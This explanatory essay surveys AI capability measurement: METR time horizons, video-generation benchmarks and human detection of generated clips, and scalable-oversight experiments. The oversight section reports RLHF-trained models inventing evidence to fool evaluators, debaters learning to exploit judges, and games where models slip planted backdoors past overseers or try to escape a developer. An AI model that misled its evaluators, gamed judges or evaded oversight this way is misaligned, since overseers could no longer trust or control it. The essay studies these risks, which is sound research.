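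A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and varied only on the rest, so a second try can't be expected to fix half of the failures. A model that succeeds half the time also needs someone to check its work every time, which may take long enough to cancel the benefit. METR notes that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

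### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, at 110 minutes. Fitting a line through the models in between gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and compared the results:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
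|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old values for the oldest models) |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Both suites show faster growth since 2024, so the acceleration is probably real, but a good part of its size depends on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. There was no fixed rule for which tasks belong in the suite, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

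The trend is still much more reliable than any one model's value. If every task length were ten times too long, models would reach each horizon about a year later than the chart shows, because a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings at 109 days each. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost uninformative, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. That is too strong, given that models have improved more than a thousandfold on it. His criticism would be more serious if the error grew with task length, which is possible because METR has timed people on very few of the long tasks.

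### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, you need tasks that it mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed, and its *February 2026 progress report* called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

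An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks four in five of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four of the true length. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the highest estimates, which pushes up the strongest models' horizons.

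In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over Mythos by arguing that the suite was exhausted only at 50% success and still had plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. The suite also has room at 95%, but METR can't measure well at that level, for the same reason that it can't measure at 99%.

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new chart, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to the technology news outlet The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

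The Epoch index gives a rough check on this. Across earlier models, each doubling of the horizon came with a gain of about five index points. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, or 3.4 doublings. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours, so the index predicts about 32 hours for Astra, fairly close to a 40-hour week. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures are limited because they rely mainly on well-defined tasks that a program can mark.

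### Real work and work that needs judgement

Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

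Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while a company's estimates presumably reflect staff who know it well. On some of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That difference could account for most of a 33-fold gap, though Naam still finds the charts badly misleading after allowing for a factor of ten. The rest of the gap is probably because real requests are vaguer and depend on more of what happened before.

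The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on that work was therefore about two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. The models are improving fast on both measures, but the lower figure is the better guide for someone planning to hand over a week's work.

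Horizons are much shorter for some other kinds of work. METR found that horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models misread the screen. One METR researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can mark. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only experts can mark such work, which makes it expensive to train on. For now, models are weakest at some of the work that people have to check by hand, and METR's staff could still tell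 that the designs were poor.

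## Video models and the tests of what they understand

A video generator makes a clip from a written description. Many different clips could fit "a dog runs along a beach", so researchers can't mark the output against a single right answer, as they would with a maths problem. The measures they use instead sometimes rank the same generators in different orders.

### From one second to thirty

In 2016, researchers at MIT trained a network to generate video clips a little over a second long and 64 pixels square. A viewer could make out a beach or a train station, but the scenes were blurry. OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, could generate sharp, silent videos up to a minute long, and Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects in May 2025.

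| Generator | Date | Length of one clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's network | 2016 | just over 1 second | 64 × 64 | no |
| Sora (preview) | February 2024 | up to 60 seconds | up to 1,920 × 1,080 | no |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 1,280 × 720 | yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 3 to 15 seconds | 1,280 × 720, with enlargement to 4K | yes |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 1,920 × 1,080 | yes |

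At 24 frames a second, a clip from Sand.ai's MAGI-2 has about 11,000 times as many pixels as one generated in 2016. Clip length hasn't grown steadily. OpenAI previewed Sora with clips of up to a minute, but the version it released in December 2024 stopped at 20 seconds. By November 2026 sound was standard and clips usually ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). 罗 (2026) reports in *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* that MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters and reached the top of a ranking based on viewers' votes. OpenAI had shut Sora down about half a year earlier, though DoNews, in *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), expects it to return.

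Users have also gained control over the result. With Google's August model, they could supply the first and last frames and extend a scene to 40 seconds, according to Mediasat's *Google выпустила видеогенератор Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash* (2026). The November version lets them replace a product or a background without starting again. Google concedes that this version is still weaker at fast sport and complex physics, Mediasat's *Google випустила відеогенератор Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) reports. Language models can also be used to make video. Claude Opus 5.5 can write code that draws an animation, so users can change a shot by editing a few lines, and DoNews describes a promotional film that cost about $2.

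### How a diffusion model turns noise into video

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) sets out a common version, rectified flow. During training, an encoder first compresses a real clip into a smaller array of numbers, *X*<sub>0</sub>. The training program then mixes this with random noise, ε:

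$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clip, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, *t* and the clip's caption. It predicts ε − *X*<sub>0</sub>, the direction from the clip towards the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

To make a new clip, the program starts with an array of pure noise. It gets a direction from the network, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this, often for dozens of steps. If one number in the array starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8, the right direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A quarter-length step the opposite way moves the number to −0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.1, and three more bring it to 0.8. A decoder then turns the finished array into frames.

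Going from noise to a finished clip in one big step would fail because many different clips fit the same starting point. If the model starts from pure noise and the caption "a dog runs along a beach", the prediction with the lowest squared error points to the average of all such clips, which is a blur. A small step towards that blur already favours some arrangements of dog and sea over others, so the next prediction averages over fewer possibilities. As the steps repeat, the layout settles first and details such as fur appear later.

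A text network converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the video network uses at every step. Many systems also run the video network without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, which makes the clip fit the prompt more closely.

The network processes many frames together, so a dog at the end of a video can resemble the dog at the start. But the training error has no term for gravity or mass. A ball that falls too slowly adds to the error only through the values the network gets wrong, and a ball of the wrong colour might add more.

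### Distances and votes

An automatic measure called Fréchet Video Distance compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A recognition network turns each clip into a list of features, and the measure compares the averages and the spread of the two sets. With a single feature it would be

$$d^2 = (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

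where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. If real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a generator whose clips all come out at exactly 5 gets a squared distance of 4. The measure thus catches a generator that keeps making the same clip. It can't score one clip, though, and it doesn't penalise impossible events as such, as Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*

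Viewers can judge individual clips. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* page, they choose between two clips without knowing which model made each, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings like those in chess. In August 2026, Gemini Omni Flash led the silent category with 1365, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 1346. On the usual Elo scale, a 19-point lead means Gemini Omni Flash would win about 53% of votes against MiniMax H3.

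A version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super was rated 1263, so viewers would prefer H3 to it about 62% of the time. But on a test that compares generated clips with footage of real physical events, Cosmos 3 Super scores 42.7 and H3 scores 39.8. The versions tested may differ, but you would expect this reversal if viewers vote mainly for clips that look good.

Viewers have no correct version of a clip to compare it with, and they notice sharp detail and attractive light more easily than a wrong speed. A dropped ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or about 11 frames at 24 frames a second. If it took 14 frames in a clip, gravity there would be about 60% of its real strength, and I doubt many voters would object.

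Viewers can also miss a puddle that is too big for the glass it came from, or an object that vanishes behind a post. Training a video generator on viewers' votes would reward it for errors that people overlook, as RLHF can.

### Comparing generated clips with filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ test from footage of 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A model receives the first three seconds, or only their last frame, usually with a description of the scene. It then generates the next five seconds, and a program compares the result with the real footage.

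Three of the four measures compare movement. The simplest divides the area where both clips show movement by the area where either does. If the real ball and the generated ball each cross 100 squares of a grid, and 50 of those squares are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. The other two movement measures also account for when or how much each area moves. The fourth measure compares pixel values. Two real takes of the same experiment overlap by 67.8% on average, because things never fall exactly the same way twice. The test therefore gives the level of agreement between real takes a score of 100.

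Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score of eight models in January 2025, at 29.5. Sora had the lowest, at 10.0, partly because it kept cutting to new shots against instructions. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model used to judge realism, was least accurate at telling Sora's clips from real ones. It picked out the generated clip in 55.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models, but with so few models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been significant.

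The test had faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 clips that models had to continue, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected these and now score each clip separately:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right) + \sum_{\text{3 overlaps}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v}{r}\right)\right]$$

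Here *v* compares the generated clip with the film, and *r* compares the two real takes. The pixel fraction is inverted because it measures error. Suppose a clip has half the overlap of the real takes on two measures, a quarter on the third, and four times their pixel error. It scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4, or 37.5%. After all the corrections, the model that had ranked first of six fell to third.

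Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 had become much worse. With the original descriptions, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the April score only to 26.5. Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI changed, so a score for a model that runs on a company's servers may not describe what customers get six months later.

The newest results come from *Cosmos 3* (2026), *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) and *World Models Need a Physical Registry*:

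| Model | Version of the test | From one frame | From three seconds of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (January 2025) | original | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super (June 2026) | original | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Verified | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| StrucPhysVideo (September 2026) | Verified | 45.5 | |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry (October 2026) | Verified | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, choosing one of ten attempts | Verified | 45.8 | 52.1 |

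On the original test, the best score for models given three seconds of film doubled in 17 months. The leading models still reach only about half the level of agreement found between two real takes of the same scene. The test may mark them somewhat too low, because a model loses marks for a plausible outcome that differs from the filmed one. Motamed (2026) reports that when people compare models' videos in pairs, their judgments broadly support the test's rankings, mainly where the models differ a lot in quality.

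### Mazes, mirrors and a glass that doesn't break

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether Veo 3 could solve visual tasks it had not been trained for. They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as sliding a red circle through a maze to a green one, and examined the clip it made. They generated 18,384 clips across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

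Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes when given ten tries at each, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. A program checked that the circle moving through the maze never crossed a wall. If the mazes were equally hard and the tries independent, solving 78% in ten tries would mean a success rate of about 14% per try. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges in photographs, again with the best of ten tries, while a specialised program scored 0.90. Veo 3 lost some marks for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped.

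Veo 3 did poorly on other tests. It could usually copy a change of colour or size from one pair of objects to another, but it did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations. In its clips, a falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself, and a golf ball passed through the neck of a vase that was too narrow for it. Its success also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded, ranging from 4% to 68% on a task that involved completing a random pattern symmetrically.

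Google's service also has a language model rewrite each prompt, and that model may have solved some tasks, such as the sudokus, before Veo generated any video. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture. So the maze result is decent evidence that Veo can work out a path, though not that it does so reliably.

### Do the models learn physics or appearances?

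On one view, a model can't predict how a video continues without learning some physics, such as how things fall and collide. The rising scores support this view. Many Physics-IQ scenes are also unusual enough that a model can't just reproduce a familiar clip.

On the other view, the models reproduce common patterns from their training videos. When Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Lumiere a red pool table, it turned the table green. When another model continued a clip of a lit match being lowered into water, it added a candle for the match to light. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the prompt specified a green background rather than a white one, possibly because its training data included so many green screens.

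The two views make different predictions about situations outside the training videos. In 2024 Kang and colleagues tested this by training video models on simulated moving balls, where the laws of motion were known exactly. The models predicted motion accurately within the range they had seen but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the nearest training example. Larger models and more data did not fix this. The videos were far simpler than those used to train commercial models, but the experiment is the most direct evidence here, and it favours the second view.

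Video models may still be able to learn physics. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* added separate slots to a video network to forecast how the scene will develop, and trained them against what really happened. This raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 37.3 to 43.6 when it was given a single frame, slightly above the score of a model four times its size. The ordinary network had evidently not learned all it could about motion from its training video. But another version, trained on the centre camera's video of the same experiments, still scored only 51.2 on the side views.

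Another objection is that video never shows a model what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Interactive world models partly address this by generating each frame from the previous frames and a user's action, such as pressing a key to turn left. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran such a world for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Developers want to train robots and other agents in these worlds, but an agent trained in a world where glasses never break would learn to handle them carelessly.

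### Can people tell generated clips from real ones?

People do only somewhat better than guessing at telling AI-generated video from real video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three judgements on each of 17,850 clips and counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) and *Synthetic Realities* (2026) used far fewer clips but had many more people judge each one.

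| Study | Judges | Clips | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | three per clip | 17,850 | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | 212 students and 13 AI specialists | 22 | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | 87 people | 36 | about 57% | 64% |

How well people spot generated video depends on the kind of clip. In *Synthetic Realities*, people recognised 79% of clips generated from a picture as generated, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. They also called 36% of the real clips generated, so they could barely tell text-to-video clips from real ones. In an eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), people were 70.8% accurate on physics scenes and 62.0% accurate on professional footage, which suggests that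 physical errors still help people spot some generated clips.

These rates would be of little use to someone scrolling through a feed. Reviewers of crisis footage called 60.3% of generated clips and 22.8% of real ones generated. If a viewer did as well on a feed where 50 of 1,000 clips were generated, they would flag about 30 generated clips and 217 real ones, so about seven out of eight flagged clips would be real.

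More time may not help much, since those reviewers could also study 16 still frames from each clip. This looks like failure by difficulty, at least for people who have only the clip to judge from. Detection programs have trouble too. In *Reality Perception Gap*, the detector D3 caught 73.9% of generated clips but wrongly flagged 43.9% of real ones. Another detector, WaveRep, flagged almost no real clips but caught only 11.9% of generated ones.

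People don't have to judge a clip by eye if it carries a record of where it came from. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into every clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and a program can check for it. The watermark is good evidence that a clip was generated, but a clip without it may have come from another company's model.

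## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger models

People who can't tell by eye whether a video is AI-generated or filmed can still check it for a watermark. Most AI output has no watermark, so people have to judge the work itself. Scalable oversight is meant to help them do that.

The term "scalable oversight" has two definitions, which match the two ways oversight fails. As Bodkin and colleagues recount, Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, which is mostly a problem of volume. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, which is a problem of difficulty. Nearly all experiments since then have been about difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as code,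 and of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than doing it, as with a sudoku. Leike and colleagues (2018) relied on this assumption when they proposed training AI systems on human judgements of the systems' work.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this isn't true in general, because a checker has to know what to look for. His best-known example is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere, so it cools less well than a two-hose design. Buyers feel the cold air and leave good reviews. They have all summer to examine the machine, but they never think to check the temperature in the next room.

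Doing a task can also be easier than checking the result. Writing a computer program that finishes is easy, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will finish. Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve from scratch.

Leike and Wentworth are probably both right about different kinds of work. A person can check a sudoku against a short, complete list of possible errors. No such list exists for an air conditioner or a business plan, so the checker catches only the flaws they think of.

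Training on human approval makes flaws that people miss more likely. After Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with RLHF in 2024, their evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before, although nobody had asked the models to hide anything. Changes in the models' output help explain the increase. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

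### Non-experts with a model's help

Researchers can test oversight of superhuman systems before any exist by choosing a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether they succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult exam questions and long reading passages with a language model. People with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, which looked encouraging. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data, they found that on the exam questions people did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many participants simply answered what they knew and copied the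 model on the rest. (People may also have talked for longer about harder questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.)

A person working with a model can outscore both the model and their own unaided score just by copying the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person alone scores 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%. By copying the model on everything unfamiliar, the person scores 20% + 80% × 0.75 = 80%, which beats the model's 75%, without finding any mistakes by examining the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

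Recchia and colleagues chose subjects their participants were unlikely to know: medicine, two branches of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each and let them question GPT-3.5. The model's answer was right for exactly three of the four. People scored 55% unaided and 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by always choosing the model's answer.

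The model was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that its replies were contradictory or worked out the answer from them. But judging from their overall score, people also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, which more than cancelled the gain.

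Giving people more time didn't solve this. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They scored 74%. A group that also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4, scored 73%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers, scoring 87.5% and 89.6%. The group of ten is too small for a firm comparison, but a good researcher could evidently find the answers.

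Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe and give it too much weight. The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of an answer made people trust all of it more. If so, checking the true statements in an answer could make people more likely to believe a false one.

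Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered the score, as it eventually did with chess engines. The pairs lost most at making decisions and gained at creating content. The overall loss did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, so it may not apply to newer systems. Even if a human reviewer lowers average accuracy, keeping one may be worthwhile if he or she catches a rare error that would have killed a patient.

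### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

A model can also point out flaws for a person to confirm, including ones the person wouldn't have thought of. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people with model-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues later used a similar approach to find bugs in code. The critic models sometimes invented problems, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. The early experiments don't settle the important question of which effect grows faster.

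*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) adds further layers of review. A reviewer compares two answers to a question, writes a critique and gives their own answer. The next reviewer does the same with two such critiques. The 32 graduate annotators first did this without AI on sets of 64 exam questions. In school mathematics, they got 66.3% right when answering, 82.5% when reviewing answers and 90.6% when reviewing critiques.

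Much of that rise came from extra work. A review of two critiques uses five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the review). A majority vote among five ordinary answers scored 81.8%, so the layers of critique and review account for about 9 of the 24 points gained. Reviewing critiques beat this kind of vote on all five exams tested, but by small margins of 1.6 to 8.8 points, or one to six questions out of 64.

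The annotators then reviewed answers and critiques by Qwen2.5-72B, a model that did better than they did on two harder exams:

| Exam | Annotators alone | Model alone | Annotators reviewing its answers | Annotators reviewing its critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English reading | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Seeing the model's answers raised the annotators' scores by 25 and 33 points. But the annotators still scored only 5.5 points higher than the model in mathematics and 1.6 in English, differences that could easily be chance with so few questions. Wen, Lou and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, and a supervisor would be needed most on the ones it always got wrong.

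In tests of AI critics, a small version of Qwen compared two answers and then gave its own. Its answer was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when both were wrong. It could sometimes identify a right answer it was shown, but it almost never produced one when both answers were wrong.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In some kinds of dispute, the judge can then settle a question by checking only a tiny part of it. Suppose one debater gives a total for 1,024 invoices and the other says it is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent picks that half. The first debater splits it again, and after ten splits the judge has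 only one invoice to read.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge could in theory settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds may grow moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the method needs an opponent who can tell which half is false, and in a long enough argument, perhaps neither debater can find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and some newer forms of debate are meant to avoid it.

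The most encouraging experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Michael and colleagues (2023) used humans as both debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

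These gains may not carry over to a system that is more capable than its judge, since a debater can win by quoting the right sentence from a passage the judge can't see. The advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated to follow. An adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any of these methods did better than they did after hearing a leading model argue for its own best answer.

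Elasky and colleagues came closer to the real problem by letting the judge see the whole task and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The score averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

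| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | visual logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | visual logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 (may be chance) |

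In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. With only five pairings, the difference between the two groups suggests a promising hypothesis about when debate helps, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim more.

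The main new evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the figure went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

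The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. The published percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 68%. Debate probably moved people towards the truth, but we can't be confident that they ended up doing better than guessing. Weighted voting by several judges was more accurate, with 45.8% correct before the debate and 65.3% after it.

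Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for any plan to use debate in training, because people are too slow to judge every exchange and a model would have to judge instead. Carro and colleagues mention two other recent experiments that did train models through debate. In one, training reduced the exploitation of flaws in the reward, but in the other the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

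### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

All the methods so far help the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked instead how much harm a poor judge does. They had a weak model label examples, trained a much stronger model on those labels, and measured

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

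If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with an adjustment that let it depart from those labels when it was confident, performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when trained to predict which answers people prefer, which is what reward models are used for in RLHF.

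A student can outdo its teacher in this way because it has already learned a lot about the task in earlier training. The labels serve mainly to identify the task, and the student tends not to learn mistakes that follow no pattern. But a strong model can learn mistakes that do follow one, as EVA-02 apparently did with ImageNet's wrong labels. Human mistakes about hard questions probably follow many patterns, including confirmation bias.

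### How oversight changes as the gap widens

A method that works when the supervised model is slightly ahead may fail when it is far ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between language models. In each game one side is the overseer and the other tries to get past it. The overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, both on the Elo scale used in chess, so that

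$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

These ratings apply to one game. Each model also has a general rating, *g*, for which Engels and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They suppose that the game rating *E* depends on the general rating like this:

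$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The curve has two plateaus with a slope between them. On the lower plateau, a model is too weak to play the game at all, so a small gain in general ability doesn't help. On the upper plateau, it already plays perfectly, so further gains don't help either. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. The slope α measures how much general ability improves play between the plateaus. Conditions would favour oversight if the slope were steep for overseers and flat for their opponents.

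Engels and colleagues fitted such curves for four games and then calculated the overseer's chances against a model 400 points ahead in general rating:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | choose between two answers after hearing a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one secret killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
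| Wargames | stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

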